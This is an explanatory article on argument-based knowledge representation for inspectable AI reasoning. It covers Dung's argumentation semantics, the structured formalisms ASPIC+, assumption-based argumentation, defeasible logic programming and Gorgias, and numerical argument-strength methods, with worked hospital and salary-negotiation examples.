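# Argument-based knowledge representation for AI systems whose reasoning people can inspect

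## What it means to represent reasoning as arguments

Argument-based knowledge representation is a family of methods in artificial intelligence (AI) that store what a system knows as arguments, which are reasons for or against conclusions. The system also records which arguments count against which others, and a program uses that record to work out which conclusions to accept. The wider research field, computational argumentation, grew out of philosophy and logic in the 1980s and 1990s. Much of the recent interest in it comes from people who want to inspect and correct the reasoning of AI systems.

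Take a hospital system that advises on antibiotics. For one patient it holds four arguments:

- *a*: The allergy clinic reports that it tested this patient and found no penicillin allergy, so the allergy entry in the patient's record is wrong.
- *b*: The patient's record lists a penicillin allergy, so penicillin is unsafe.
- *c*: The guideline for this infection recommends penicillin, so the patient should get it.
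- *d*: The family doctor reports that the clinic tested a different patient with the same name.

Argument *a* attacks *b* because it denies the entry that *b* relies on. Argument *b* attacks *c* because an allergy overrides a general recommendation. Arguments *a* and *d* attack each other because the clinic and the doctor cannot both be right about which patient the clinic saw.

A pharmacist who knows nothing about the program should be able to read these statements, see why the system did or did not recommend penicillin, and find the statement to change if the advice is wrong. If the family doctor phones to say that she was the one who confused the two patients, the pharmacist deletes *d* and the program recomputes its advice. In *Strength Change Explanations in Quantitative Argumentation*, Kampik, Yin and colleagues (2026) call this property contestability, which means that a machine has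 to explain its results and people have to be able to challenge them. People can also correct the system by adding arguments. In a case from *Argumentative Human-AI Decision-Making* (2026), a physician adds the argument that a patient has a contraindication, the solver propagates the change through the graph, and the advice can change to avoiding the drug.

An argument-based system need not recommend anything. *Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI* (Yin, Miller and colleagues, 2026) proposes argumentation as the formal basis for systems that present competing hypotheses, with the evidence for and against each, and leave the choice to a person. As a position paper, it is evidence of what researchers want from the representation, not of how well it works.

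### Deciding by argument and explaining afterwards

Two systems can show a user the same diagram of arguments but deserve very different amounts of trust. The hospital system above computes its advice from the four arguments. Another system might get its advice from a neural network, then use a second program to draw a diagram that makes the advice look reasonable. Deleting *d* can change the hospital system's advice, but in the other system it would change only the diagram.

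*Argumentative XAI* (Čyras, Rago et al., 2021), a survey of explainable AI built on argumentation, calls an explanation intrinsic when the system itself decides by argument, and post-hoc when someone derives the arguments from a system that works in another way. Its example of an intrinsic explanation comes from a film recommender that did not suggest *Hulk* to a user called Ana. The recommender had an argument for the film and an undefeated argument against it, and the explanation shows both.

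The survey divides post-hoc explanations into complete and approximate ones. A complete explanation rests on an exact translation into arguments. In one scheduling tool, each argument stands for assigning a certain job to a certain machine, and the attacks encode the scheduling constraints. An inefficient schedule appears as a set of arguments that contains an attack, and the attack shows the user which two jobs to swap. The scheduler itself does not use arguments, but the user can rely on the explanation because the translation loses nothing that matters to the question. An approximate explanation has no such guarantee. Of the 24 systems in the survey's overview table, nine are intrinsic, nine are complete and six are approximate. The two that explain neural networks are both approximate.

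The survey acknowledges that the boundaries are not sharp, and language models have blurred them further. *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs* (2026) describes ArgEval, a system in which a language model extracts the relevant parameters from a case. A fixed calculation over a graph of arguments with numerical strengths then produces the prediction. The paper calls the graph an inherently faithful explanation, which is right for the step from graph to prediction but does not cover the reading of the case. If the language model misreads a patient's file, the graph will faithfully explain a conclusion drawn from the wrong facts.

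### Where the idea came from

In everyday reasoning, new information can overturn a conclusion, as when a doctor chooses penicillin and then learns that the patient is allergic to it. Classical logic doesn't allow this, because adding a premise never removes a conclusion. Philosophers call reasoning that does allow it defeasible, and AI researchers call it nonmonotonic. By the 1980s, researchers had developed several competing formal accounts of it. Raymond Reiter's default logic, for instance, had rules that apply as long as nothing contradicts them. Logic programming, in which a program consists of facts and rules, had "negation as failure", which treats a statement as false when the program cannot prove it.

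The philosopher John Pollock's theory of reasoning deals directly with arguments and the considerations that defeat them. *OSCAR* describes the fully implemented software agent he based on this theory, which has a general-purpose defeasible reasoner at its core. Pollock started from the idea that an intelligent agent has to function while ignorant of most facts, so it must draw conclusions that it may later have to withdraw.

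Phan Minh Dung, a computer scientist at the Asian Institute of Technology in Bangkok, unified these approaches in *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning* (1995). He ignored the content of arguments and used a graph showing only which arguments attack which others. He then proved that the main existing formalisms, which had looked unrelated because they build their arguments differently, were special cases of this framework. Reiter's default logic corresponds to one way of accepting arguments in such a graph, the stable semantics (defined below). Pollock's theory corresponds to another, the grounded semantics, provided that each argument has only finitely many attackers. Two standard readings of logic programs correspond to the same two semantics.

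Dung also showed the reverse, that a logic program of two rules can evaluate any such graph:

- acceptable(X) ← not defeated(X)
- defeated(X) ← attacks(Y, X), acceptable(Y)

An argument is acceptable if no acceptable argument attacks it. This definition is circular, and most of the difficulty in the theory comes from deciding which arguments to accept when the attacks also form a cycle.

### Dung's definitions

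An argumentation framework is a pair (Args, R), where Args is a set of arguments and R ⊆ Args × Args is the attack relation. An argument x attacks an argument y when (x, y) ∈ R.

A set S of arguments is conflict-free if no member attacks itself or another member, meaning that there are no x, y ∈ S with (x, y) ∈ R. S defends an argument x if it attacks every attacker of x, meaning that for each y with (y, x) ∈ R, there is some z ∈ S with (z, y) ∈ R. Let F(S) be the set of all arguments that S defends. S is admissible if it is conflict-free and defends all its members, so that S ⊆ F(S). An admissible set is a position that someone could hold in a debate without contradicting themselves or leaving any objection unanswered.

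Dung's four semantics all build on this. In the table, S⁺ stands for the set of arguments that S attacks.

| Semantics | What counts as an extension | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | A conflict-free set containing exactly the arguments it defends | S is conflict-free and S = F(S) |
| Grounded | The smallest complete extension | S is the least set with S = F(S) |
| Preferred | An admissible set that cannot grow and stay admissible | S is admissible and no admissible S′ has S ⊂ S′ |
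| Stable | A conflict-free set that attacks everything outside it | S is conflict-free and S ∪ S⁺ = Args |

A complete extension suits a reasoner who believes everything he can defend. Every framework has exactly one grounded extension, and in a finite graph a person can find it by hand by accepting the arguments that have no attackers, adding the arguments those defend, and repeating until nothing changes. Every framework also has at least one preferred extension, because adding a defended argument to an admissible set leaves it admissible. Every stable extension is preferred and every preferred extension is complete, but some frameworks have no stable extension.

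These definitions cover only the second of three steps in argumentation. In *Abstract Argumentation Frameworks and Their Semantics*, Baroni, Caminada and Giacomin divide the process into building arguments and attacks from a knowledge base (usually made up of facts and rules), choosing the acceptable sets of arguments, and identifying their conclusions. They warn against treating the second step as a self-sufficient account of argumentation.

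The steps depend on each other, as *An introduction to argumentation semantics* by Baroni, Caminada and Giacomin shows with a puzzle. John, Mary and Suzy each want to ride a tandem, which gives three arguments, one for each of them being on it. The tandem has only two seats. The three arguments do not attack one another, because any two of the friends can ride together, so the three plus the fact about the seats form a conflict-free set whose conclusions contradict each other. Admissibility rules this set out, because any two of the riders and the seat limit give an argument that the third stays off, and nothing in the set attacks that argument in return.

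### The example in full

In the hospital example, Args = {*a*, *b*, *c*, *d*} and R = {(*a*, *b*), (*b*, *c*), (*a*, *d*), (*d*, *a*)}. Eight sets are conflict-free, and the definitions sort them as follows.

| Conflict-free set S | What S defends, F(S) | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| ∅ | ∅ | Complete, and therefore grounded |
| {*a*} | {*a*, *c*} | Admissible but not complete: it defends *c* and omits it |
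| {*b*} | ∅ | Not admissible: no answer to *a* |
| {*c*} | ∅ | Not admissible: no answer to *b* |
| {*d*} | {*b*, *d*} | Admissible but not complete: it defends *b* and omits it |
| {*a*, *c*} | {*a*, *c*} | Complete, preferred and stable |
| {*b*, *d*} | {*b*, *d*} | Complete, preferred and stable |
| {*c*, *d*} | {*b*, *d*} | Not admissible: no answer to *b* |

The grounded extension is empty because every argument has an attacker, which leaves the procedure no unattacked argument to start from. The two preferred extensions are coherent accounts of the patient. In {*a*, *c*}, the clinic is right, the allergy entry is wrong and the patient gets penicillin. In {*b*, *d*}, the clinic tested someone else, the entry stands and penicillin is unsafe. The last row shows why sets must be admissible, since anyone who accepted {*c*, *d*} would give penicillin while believing that the only evidence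 against the allergy came from the wrong patient.

Now the pharmacist deletes *d*, which also removes both attacks between *a* and *d*. The remaining attacks form a chain: *a* attacks *b*, and *b* attacks *c*. Nothing attacks *a* now, so F(∅) = {*a*}. Argument *a* defends *c* against *b*, so F({*a*}) = {*a*, *c*}. Applying F again adds nothing, so {*a*, *c*} is the grounded extension. It is also the only complete, preferred and stable extension. Dung proved that his four semantics always give the same single extension when no endless chain of attacks leads back from any argument, which in a finite graph means that the attacks contain no cycle. The choice among the four can therefore affect the outcome only where there is a cycle, so the author of a knowledge base can look for cycles to see where the choice might matter.

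Instead of listing extensions, a program can label each argument *in* (accepted), *out* (attacked by an accepted argument) or *undecided*. The labels express the same result and are often easier to show to people. Under the grounded semantics, all four arguments are undecided before the deletion. Afterward, *a* and *c* are in and *b* is out. A list of accepted arguments doesn't distinguish out from undecided, and a pharmacist would want to know whether the system has rejected penicillin or left it undecided.

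### Cautious and bold acceptance

When a semantics produces several extensions, a system needs a rule for turning them into an answer. It accepts an argument credulously if at least one extension contains it, and sceptically if every extension does. In the original example, a system using the preferred semantics accepts all four arguments credulously and none sceptically. The credulously accepted arguments include both *a* and *b*, although one attacks the other and nobody could hold both. A system that answers credulously should therefore show the whole extension behind each answer, so that users don't combine arguments from incompatible extensions.

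Sceptical acceptance under the preferred semantics can accept more arguments than the grounded extension contains. Suppose there is a damp patch on a ceiling. Argument *p* blames the kitchen pipe and *q* blames the bathroom pipe, and the two attack each other. Both attack *r*, the argument that the plumbing is sound, and *r* attacks *s*, the argument for calling a plumber. The preferred extensions are {*p*, *s*} and {*q*, *s*}, so *s* is accepted whichever pipe is blamed. The grounded extension is empty. Baroni and colleagues include this pattern in their handbook chapter under the name of floating acceptance. Whether to trust *s* depends partly on *p* and *q*. Calling the plumber is sensible if they are the only two possible causes, but if both are guesses, there is some reason to follow the grounded semantics and not accept *s*.

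The stable semantics leaves no argument undecided, so one unrelated argument can eliminate every extension. For example, the penicillin chain (without *d*) might gain an argument *e* that attacks itself, perhaps from a form stating that everything on the form is false. No conflict-free set can contain *e*, and nothing else attacks *e*, so no stable extension exists and the advice about penicillin is lost, although the preferred extension is still {*a*, *c*}. For this reason Baroni and colleagues, in their introduction to the subject, rule out the stable semantics for imperfect rules of thumb, such as those for choosing a patient's treatment. They recommend it for constraint problems like sudoku, where each extension is a solution and a puzzle without a solution should have no extension.

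Dung disagreed with the common view that a knowledge base with no stable extension must contain a mistake. In his example, a matchmaking problem where anyone may marry anyone, two people love each other and three others form a triangle in which each loves the next. The triangle leaves the problem with no stable extension, even though the knowledge base describes the situation accurately. The one preferred extension still correctly contains the happy couple.

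Later researchers proposed further semantics, mostly to repair or refine these four:

- Semi-stable semantics selects the complete extensions that leave as little as possible undecided. It agrees with the stable semantics whenever a stable extension exists.
- Ideal semantics takes the largest admissible set that lies inside every preferred extension, and so is a little less cautious than grounded. Eager semantics does the same with the semi-stable extensions.
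- Naive semantics takes the largest conflict-free sets and ignores the direction of attacks. It would accept {*c*, *d*} in the hospital example.
- Stage semantics selects conflict-free sets that, together with what they attack, cover as much of the graph as possible.
- CF2 semantics gives up admissibility in order to treat cycles of odd and even length alike, and stage2 combines its approach with that of stage semantics.

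In practice, a builder working with rules of thumb usually chooses between the grounded and preferred semantics. Baroni and colleagues call this choice to some extent a matter of taste, since grounded suits someone who wants to conclude as little as possible and preferred suits someone who wants to conclude as much as possible. The harm a mistake could do seems a better guide. A wrong answer about the allergy could kill the patient, while "undecided" only means a phone call to the clinic, so a cautious system should use the grounded semantics there. The grounded semantics also takes less computation. A program that suggests possible diagnoses for a doctor to investigate should use the preferred semantics and show every coherent account, because missing a possibility does more harm than including an extra one.

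One application may need both grounded and preferred semantics. Suppose that two antibiotics other than penicillin would suit the patient equally well and that the patient should take only one. The arguments for the two drugs attack each other. The grounded semantics accepts neither, which would leave the infection untreated, whereas the preferred semantics gives two extensions, and the doctor can pick either. In *Combining sceptical epistemic reasoning with credulous practical reasoning*, Prakken combines the two semantics, on the view that in certain contexts people reason sceptically about what is true and credulously about what to do. He gives a dialogue-based proof procedure for the combined semantics and proves it sound and complete. In the hospital, such a system could leave the disagreement between the clinic and the family doctor unresolved and still help to choose the antibiotic.

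## Writing rules, exceptions and priorities

Dung's definitions start from a finished graph, so someone has to decide what the arguments are and which ones conflict. In structured argumentation, the author writes facts, assumptions and rules, and a program chains them into arguments and derives the attacks. The program finds all the conflicts that the rules express, and only those, whereas an author who draws attacks by hand can easily forget one.

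ASPIC+, assumption-based argumentation, defeasible logic programming and Gorgias are four widely used ways to represent rules, exceptions and priorities. They differ mainly in which parts of an argument can be attacked and in how an author ranks one reason above another.

### Building arguments in ASPIC+

ASPIC+ grew out of a European research project that ran from 2004 to 2007. Modgil and Prakken (2013), in *The ASPIC+ framework for structured argumentation*, describe it as a framework for specifying systems, so whoever specifies a system chooses its logical language, its rules and how it ranks arguments. Premises are either axioms or ordinary premises, and only the ordinary ones can be attacked. Strict rules, written →, guarantee their conclusions, while defeasible rules, written ⇒, only create a presumption in favour of theirs.

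The hospital example needs six defeasible rules. The symbol ¬ means "not", and ¬h1 means that rule h1 does not apply.

| Name | Rule | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| h1 | infection ⇒ penicillin | Patients with this infection normally get penicillin |
| h2 | record ⇒ allergic | A patient whose record lists an allergy normally has it |
| h3 | allergic ⇒ ¬h1 | The guideline does not apply to allergic patients |
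| h4 | clinic ⇒ tested | If the clinic reports a clear test for this patient, it normally tested this patient |
| h5 | tested ⇒ ¬h2 | After a clear test, the record is no reason to believe in the allergy |
| h6 | doctor ⇒ ¬tested | If the family doctor reports a mix-up, the clinic normally tested someone else |

The premises "record", "clinic" and "doctor" are axioms, since nobody doubts that the entry exists or that the clinic and the doctor made their reports. "Infection" is an ordinary premise because the diagnosis could be wrong.

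The program starts with the premises, each of which is a small argument. It then applies rules to the conclusions of existing arguments, making larger arguments that contain the existing ones as sub-arguments. Argument *b*, for instance, now runs from "record" to "allergic" to ¬h1 and contains two smaller arguments. The four arguments of the original graph become ten.

One argument can attack another in three ways:

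- It undermines the other by contradicting an ordinary premise. A laboratory report that the infection is viral would undermine *c*.
- It rebuts the other by contradicting a conclusion that a defeasible rule produced. The clinic's argument for "tested" and the doctor's argument for "¬tested" rebut each other.
- It undercuts the other by denying that a defeasible rule applies in this case. Argument *b* undercuts *c* in this way: the guideline may be perfectly sound, but it doesn't cover this patient. Argument *a* undercuts *b*.

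Nobody can attack a strict step, so anyone who rejects its conclusion has to attack something earlier in the argument. An attack on a sub-argument is also an attack on everything built on it, so the doctor's report attacks both the claim that the clinic tested this patient and the argument against the allergy entry.

Priorities then determine which attacks succeed. Modgil and Prakken call a successful attack a defeat, and the defeats are the arrows in the graph to which Dung's semantics apply. An undercutting attack always succeeds. A rebutting or undermining attack succeeds unless the specific sub-argument it targets is stronger than the attacker. Without priorities, the hospital rules give the same two preferred extensions as before. If the hospital trusts the clinic more than the doctor's recollection and ranks h6 below h4, the doctor's attack fails and the clinic's succeeds. The grounded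 extension then contains the argument for penicillin.

### From ranked rules to ranked arguments

The person writing the rules usually ranks them individually, but resolving an attack requires comparing whole arguments, which may each use several rules. Modgil and Prakken define two ways to derive a ranking of arguments from a ranking of rules. The last-link ordering compares only the last defeasible rules in the two arguments. The weakest-link ordering compares all their defeasible rules and ordinary premises.

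Last-link and weakest-link can give opposite answers. In one of Modgil and Prakken's examples, a professor snores in a library. Snoring counts as misbehaviour, and the library may deny access to people who misbehave, but professors have a right of access. The rule about denying access ranks highest, the rule about professors next, and the rule that snoring is misbehaviour lowest. Last-link compares only the two rules about access, so the professor is denied access. Weakest-link also considers the rule that snoring is misbehaviour, which ranks below the rule about professors, so the professor keeps access.

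Modgil and Prakken then give an example with the same structure but a different subject. Someone born in Scotland is presumably Scottish, and Scots presumably like whisky, but fitness lovers presumably don't. Here the doubtful first step seems to weaken the whole chain, which favours weakest-link. They report the view that last-link suits legal and other normative rules, while weakest-link suits reasoning about what is true. A system that applies hospital policy to uncertain diagnoses involves both kinds of reasoning, so its author should test some cases under each ordering.

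Under last-link, an argument with no defeasible rules ranks above any argument that has one, so a defeasible argument can never defeat a bare ordinary premise. If the laboratory's finding rests on a defeasible rule, it cannot defeat the premise "infection". An author who wants the diagnosis to stay open to challenge should make it the conclusion of a defeasible rule, such as "examination ⇒ infection".

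### Conditions for sound conclusions

The tandem puzzle showed that a set of arguments without internal attacks can still have contradictory conclusions. In 2007 Martin Caminada and Leila Amgoud proposed four rationality postulates, conditions that rule out such results. Modgil and Prakken's version for ASPIC+ applies to every complete extension E. Conc(E) is the set of conclusions of the arguments in E, and Cl(S) is the set S plus everything that follows from it by strict rules.

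| Postulate | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Sub-argument closure | If E contains an argument, it contains all its sub-arguments |
| Closure under strict rules | Conc(E) = Cl(Conc(E)) |
| Direct consistency | Conc(E) contains no statement together with its negation |
| Indirect consistency | Cl(Conc(E)) contains no statement together with its negation |

Three innocent-looking rules are enough to violate them. Suppose that a man wears a ring and is a party animal, and that the author writes:

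- ring ⇒ married
- party animal ⇒ bachelor
- married → ¬bachelor

The author ranks the ring rule below the party rule and uses the last-link ordering. The argument for "¬bachelor" depends on the weaker ring rule, so its attack on the argument for "bachelor" fails. The argument for "bachelor" cannot attack back, because "¬bachelor" comes from a strict rule. No attack succeeds, so every semantics accepts all the arguments, and the system concludes that the man both is and is not a bachelor.

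The missing rule is "bachelor → ¬married", the transposition of the third rule. Once the author adds it, the party argument extends to "¬married" and defeats the argument for "married". The system then concludes only that the man is an unmarried bachelor.

Modgil and Prakken show that allowing attacks on strict conclusions causes a different failure. If all the rules have equal priority, one stable extension accepts "married" and "bachelor" but neither of the negations that follow from them, which violates strict closure and indirect consistency.

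Modgil and Prakken proved that ASPIC+ satisfies all four postulates under three conditions. The strict rules must include their transpositions (or have an equivalent property called contraposition), the axioms must remain consistent when the strict rules are applied, and the ranking of arguments must be what they call reasonable. Last-link and weakest-link rankings are both reasonable. A knowledge base with no strict rules and no axioms satisfies the postulates under any ranking, but the guarantee is then weaker. For example, if "married ⇒ ¬bachelor" is only defeasible, a system can accept both "married" and "bachelor" without violating any postulate.

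### Putting all the doubt into assumptions

Assumption-based argumentation has only one kind of attack. The rule writer marks some statements as assumptions and gives each assumption a contrary, a statement that counts against it. *A tutorial on assumption-based argumentation* defines an argument as a deduction from rules and a set of assumptions. One argument attacks another when its conclusion is the contrary of an assumption the other uses, so an argument that uses no assumptions cannot be attacked.

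With the four premises as facts, the hospital example becomes:

| Rule | Assumption in the rule | Its contrary |
|---|---|---|
| penicillin ← infection, usual_case | usual_case | allergic |
| allergic ← record, record_right | record_right | tested |
| tested ← clinic, clinic_right | clinic_right | mix_up |
| mix_up ← doctor, doctor_right | doctor_right | tested |

The preferred extensions are now sets of assumptions: {usual_case, clinic_right} and {record_right, doctor_right}. A pharmacist can read the first as "give penicillin, assuming that this is a usual case and the clinic is right", and can then check each assumption. The tutorial's dispute procedures find such sets by simulating a game between a proponent and an opponent. The procedures are provably correct for the semantics they compute, but they require a "flat" framework, in which no rule has an assumption as its conclusion.

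The basic formalism has no priorities. *Assumption-Based Argumentation* (Čyras, Fan and colleagues) describes ways to write preferences into the rules, and extensions such as ABA+ that add preferences as a separate component. Either approach works, but if preferences are written into the rules, a reader has to work out from the assumptions which reason was meant to take priority.

### Testing one conclusion at a time

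Defeasible logic programming (DeLP) also has facts, strict rules and defeasible rules, but it organises the computation around a question. To answer whether the patient should get penicillin, the program builds an argument for penicillin and looks for defeaters. *A Logic Programming Framework for Possibilistic Argumentation with Vague Knowledge* (2012) explains, for a version of DeLP that gives each argument a numerical degree, that the analysis has to be recursive because defeaters are also arguments and may have defeaters of their own.

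The result is a dialectical tree, with the original argument at the root and each argument's defeaters directly below it. The program marks each argument as defeated or undefeated, working from the bottom up. An argument with no defeaters is undefeated, and any other argument is undefeated only if all its defeaters are defeated. In García and Simari's *Defeasible Logic Programming*, a conclusion is "warranted" if some argument for it is undefeated at the root of its tree. A conclusion that follows from facts and strict rules alone is always warranted.

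Suppose the doctor has withdrawn her report, and the program ranks *b* above *c* and *a* above *b*. The tree for penicillin then has *c* at the root, *b* below it and *a* below that. Argument *a* is undefeated, so *b* is defeated, which leaves *c* undefeated. A reader can follow the tree like the transcript of a debate, and sees only the arguments that bear on the question. The tree doesn't show the complete alternative accounts of the patient that preferred extensions provide.

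### The salary policy in Gorgias

Gorgias is a reasoning system for logic programming with priorities. It treats priorities as rules that can have conditions, conflict with each other and be ranked by other rules. *rAIson* (Moraitis, Spanoudakis and Kakas, 2026) illustrates this with an agent that negotiates a salary. The agent should accept an offer above the expected salary and refuse a low one. It should also refuse an offer close to the expected salary, unless yearly raises would bring the salary well above the expected level within two years.

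Their platform, rAIson, translates this policy into Gorgias code. A typical line, with its condition shortened, is `rule(r3, refuse, []) :- close.` It contains a label, a conclusion, a list of conditions that other arguments may challenge (empty here) and, after the `:-` sign, the conditions that the program treats as settled. The full policy has seven rules:

| Label | Conclusion | Condition |
|---|---|---|
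| r1 | accept | The offer is above the expected salary |
| r2 | refuse | The offer is low |
| r3 | refuse | The offer is close to the expected salary |
| r4 | accept | The offer is close to the expected salary |
| p1 | r3 is stronger than r4 | None |
| p2 | r4 is stronger than r3 | The raise plan is good enough |
| c1 | p2 is stronger than p1 | None |

Two further lines declare that "accept" and "refuse" conflict. They are easy to overlook, but without them Gorgias would not treat r3 and r4 as conflicting and could derive both "accept" and "refuse" for the same offer.

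Rule r4 only makes it possible for the agent to accept a close offer, and the priorities determine when acceptance takes precedence. The rule looks odd on its own because nobody wants the agent to accept every close offer, so anyone checking the policy has to read r4 together with p1, p2 and c1.

*Argumentation Based Decision Making for Autonomous Agents* (Kakas and Moraitis, 2003) gives the definitions behind Gorgias. An argument is a set of rules that may include priority rules. A set X attacks a set Y when they reach contrary conclusions and X is at least as strong, meaning that if Y has a priority rule that ranks one of its rules in the conflict above one of X's, X must also have one that ranks one of its own above one of Y's. Admissibility works as in Dung's framework, and credulous and sceptical acceptance work as they do under the preferred semantics.

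When an offer is close and there is no raise plan, rules r3 and r4 both apply, and without priorities they attack each other. The set {r3, p1} ranks r3 above r4. r4 could attack this set only with a priority in its own favour, but p2, which would provide one, does not apply. Only refusal has an admissible argument, so the agent refuses.

With the raise plan, p2 also applies. The sets {r3, p1} and {r4, p2} now conflict over the offer and over which rule is stronger. Rule c1 resolves the second conflict. The set {p2, c1} attacks {r3, p1} by implying that r4 is stronger than r3. The set {r3, p1} is not admissible because it contains nothing that ranks p1 above p2, so it cannot attack back. The set {r4, p2, c1} defends itself against all its attackers, so the agent accepts. Without c1, both decisions would have been admissible.

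### Finding and repairing a dilemma

Suppose the applicant expects 40,000 and counts anything within 10% as close and anything under 38,000 as low. An offer of 37,000 is both low and close. If it comes with the raise plan, r2 supports refusal, while r4, p2 and c1 support acceptance.

The priorities still remove {r3, p1}, but none of them involves r2. The sets {r2} and {r4, p2, c1} attack each other, because neither contains a priority that would prevent the other's attack. Both sets are admissible, so there is a dilemma in which accepting and refusing each hold credulously and neither holds sceptically. The table shows the outcome for each combination in which the offer is close.

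| Facts | Admissible case for accepting | Admissible case for refusing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close | None | {r3, p1} | Refuse |
| Close, raise plan | {r4, p2, c1} | None | Accept |
| Low, close | None | {r2} | Refuse |
| Low, close, raise plan | {r4, p2, c1} | {r2} | Dilemma |
| Above, close | {r1} | {r3, p1} | Dilemma |
| Above, close, raise plan | {r1} | None | Accept |

The third row shows that the gap is easy to miss. If a low, close offer is tested without a raise plan, r3 and p1 defeat r4 before the missing priority matters, so the test would not reveal the gap. Asking Gorgias only whether the agent can accept the offer of 37,000 would also miss it, because the answer is yes. The author has to ask whether the agent can refuse too, and treat two positive answers as a warning.

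*GORGIAS* (Kakas, Moraitis and Spanoudakis, 2018) describes a more systematic check. The rule writer makes a table with a row for each situation and a column for each option, then looks for situations that might occur together but favour different options. For each combination, the writer either rules it out as impossible or states a preference. An authoring tool built on Gorgias lists these combinations automatically.

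In the salary policy, the author has three reasonable repairs:

- Define "low" and "close" so that they cannot overlap. This suits an author who never meant them to.
- Add a priority p3 that makes r2 stronger than r4. The agent then refuses every low offer, whatever raises the employer promises.
- Add a priority that makes r4 stronger than r2 when the raise plan is good enough. The agent then accepts the offer of 37,000.

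The original wording does not settle which of these is right. "Refuse an offer when the offered salary is low" has no exception, which favours p3, but the clause about raises could override it. The author has to decide, and should then rerun every row of the table to check that the repair has not changed the other results.

The fifth row shows a separate gap. An offer of 41,000 is both above the expected salary and close to it, so r1 and r3 conflict even though the applicant would surely accept. Giving r1 priority over r3 resolves the conflict.

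Some dilemmas are intentional. In a seller's policy from Spanoudakis (2023), the shop normally sells at the high price, but a regular customer who pays cash can get either the high or the low price. In high season, another priority leaves only the high price. When missing information causes the dilemma, Gorgias can also reason backwards, assuming a condition that an author has declared "abducible" and reporting the assumption. If the raise plan were abducible, the agent could report that it would accept a close offer if the plan exists, and someone could ask the employer whether it does.

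### Choosing a formalism

| Formalism | What the author writes | How the author expresses priority | What the reader sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASPIC+ | Premises, strict and defeasible rules, names for rules | A ranking of arguments, often derived from ranked rules and premises | Argument trees and the exact point of each attack |
| Assumption-based argumentation | Rules, assumptions and contraries | In the rules, or through an extension such as ABA+ | The assumptions on which a conclusion depends |
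| Defeasible logic programming | Facts, strict and defeasible rules | A criterion for comparing arguments | A tree of objections and replies for one question |
| Gorgias | Rules for options, priority rules and declared conflicts | Rules that can have conditions and rank other priorities | The decision rules and priorities behind an option |

In assumption-based argumentation, an author could write the salary policy more briefly, using the rule "accept ← close, raise_plan". The refusal rule for close offers would include an assumption that the raise plan defeats. But if the author also writes "refuse ← low" with no assumption, an offer that is low, close and has the plan produces two arguments that no other argument can attack. The system then both accepts and refuses the offer, and the author sees no dilemma that would reveal the problem. The author can restore the conflict by adding to each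 rule an assumption whose contrary is the opposite decision.

Assumption-based argumentation is therefore a good choice when the main question is which assumptions to trust and few reasons need ranking, as in the hospital example. ASPIC+ is better when people may dispute facts, conclusions and the use of rules in different ways, as in a legal case, or when the designer needs the proven guarantees about consistency, but the designer must make the most decisions with it. Defeasible logic programming suits a system that answers separate questions and should show the objections to each answer.

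Gorgias is the best fit for choosing among options under a policy with exceptions to exceptions. Its priorities are separate rules, so an author can change one without rewriting the rest. In an example from Kakas and Moraitis, employees must generally give a superior an object on request, and a company can limit this to direct managers by replacing one priority rule. The labels also help readers follow the reasoning behind a decision. Spanoudakis, Kakas and Koumi, in *Application Level Explanations for Argumentation-based Decision Making*, take the basic reasons for a decision from its ordinary rules and the reasons for preferring it from its priority rules. For the close offer with a raise plan, r4 supplies the reason to accept, and p2 and c1 supply the reasons it takes priority over the case for refusing.

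## Numerical argument strength and argument structures drawn from trained models

Dung's semantics label each argument as accepted, rejected or undecided. These three labels are enough when a single reason should settle the question, as when a confirmed allergy rules out penicillin, but they are too coarse when several reasons of different weight bear on the question and none is decisive.

Suppose a doctor has to decide whether a patient should stay in hospital overnight. A high fever is a reason to stay, and a normal blood test is a reason to go home. If the argument graph represents the blood test as an attack on the argument for staying, Dung's semantics reject that argument because nothing attacks the blood test, however high the fever is or unreliable the test is.

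Weighted bipolar frameworks, which most papers call quantitative bipolar argumentation frameworks, add a support relation and numerical scores. *Interpreting Neural Networks as Quantitative Argumentation Frameworks* (Potyka, 2020) defines one as a set of arguments, an attack relation, a support relation and a function β that gives each argument a starting score between 0 and 1, which is its strength before anyone considers its attackers and supporters. A gradual semantics is a rule for calculating each argument's final strength σ, where 0 means fully rejected and 1 means fully accepted.

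### Two ways to calculate strength

DF-QuAD (discontinuity-free quantitative argumentation debate) first combines an argument's supporters into one number and its attackers into another:

- Pro(a) = 1 − ∏ (1 − σ(b)), multiplying over all supporters b of a
- Con(a) = 1 − ∏ (1 − σ(b)), multiplying over all attackers b of a

The difference between the two then moves the argument away from its starting score:

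- If Pro(a) ≥ Con(a), then σ(a) = β(a) + (1 − β(a)) × (Pro(a) − Con(a))
- If Con(a) > Pro(a), then σ(a) = β(a) − β(a) × (Con(a) − Pro(a))

Suppose the argument for staying overnight has a starting score of 0.5, the fever supports it with a strength of 0.8, and the blood test attacks it with a strength of 0.6. Support exceeds attack by 0.2, so the score moves a fifth of the way from 0.5 to 1 and ends at 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6. If the hospital repeats the blood test with a more reliable method and the test's strength rises to 0.9, attack exceeds support by 0.1 and the score becomes 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.45.

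The quadratic energy model adds strengths instead of multiplying them. It subtracts the sum of the attackers' strengths from the sum of the supporters' strengths to get the energy E, then uses E² / (1 + E²) in place of the difference between Pro and Con. *Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making* (2026) gives versions of both formulas in which each attack or support has a weight that multiplies the strength passing along it. Setting every weight to 1 gives the formulas here.

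The two methods can disagree considerably, as these cases with a starting score of 0.5 show.

| Supporters | Attackers | DF-QuAD | Quadratic energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.495 |
| 0.8, 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.68 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.50 | 0.05 |

Quadratic energy squares differences, which reduces the effect of small ones. The last row shows the main weakness of DF-QuAD. One supporter of strength 1 makes Pro equal to 1, and Con can never exceed 1, so no number of attackers can push the argument below its starting score. Potyka compares the two methods on fourteen properties. Both treat attack and support symmetrically, and in both an attacker and a supporter of equal strength cancel out. Only quadratic energy is "open-minded", meaning that enough strong attackers or supporters can bring any argument as close to 0 or 1 as desired. According to *Argumentation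 for Common Ground* (2026), an extra attacker never strengthens an argument under either method, but only quadratic energy meets the stricter requirement that an extra attacker of non-zero strength must normally weaken it.

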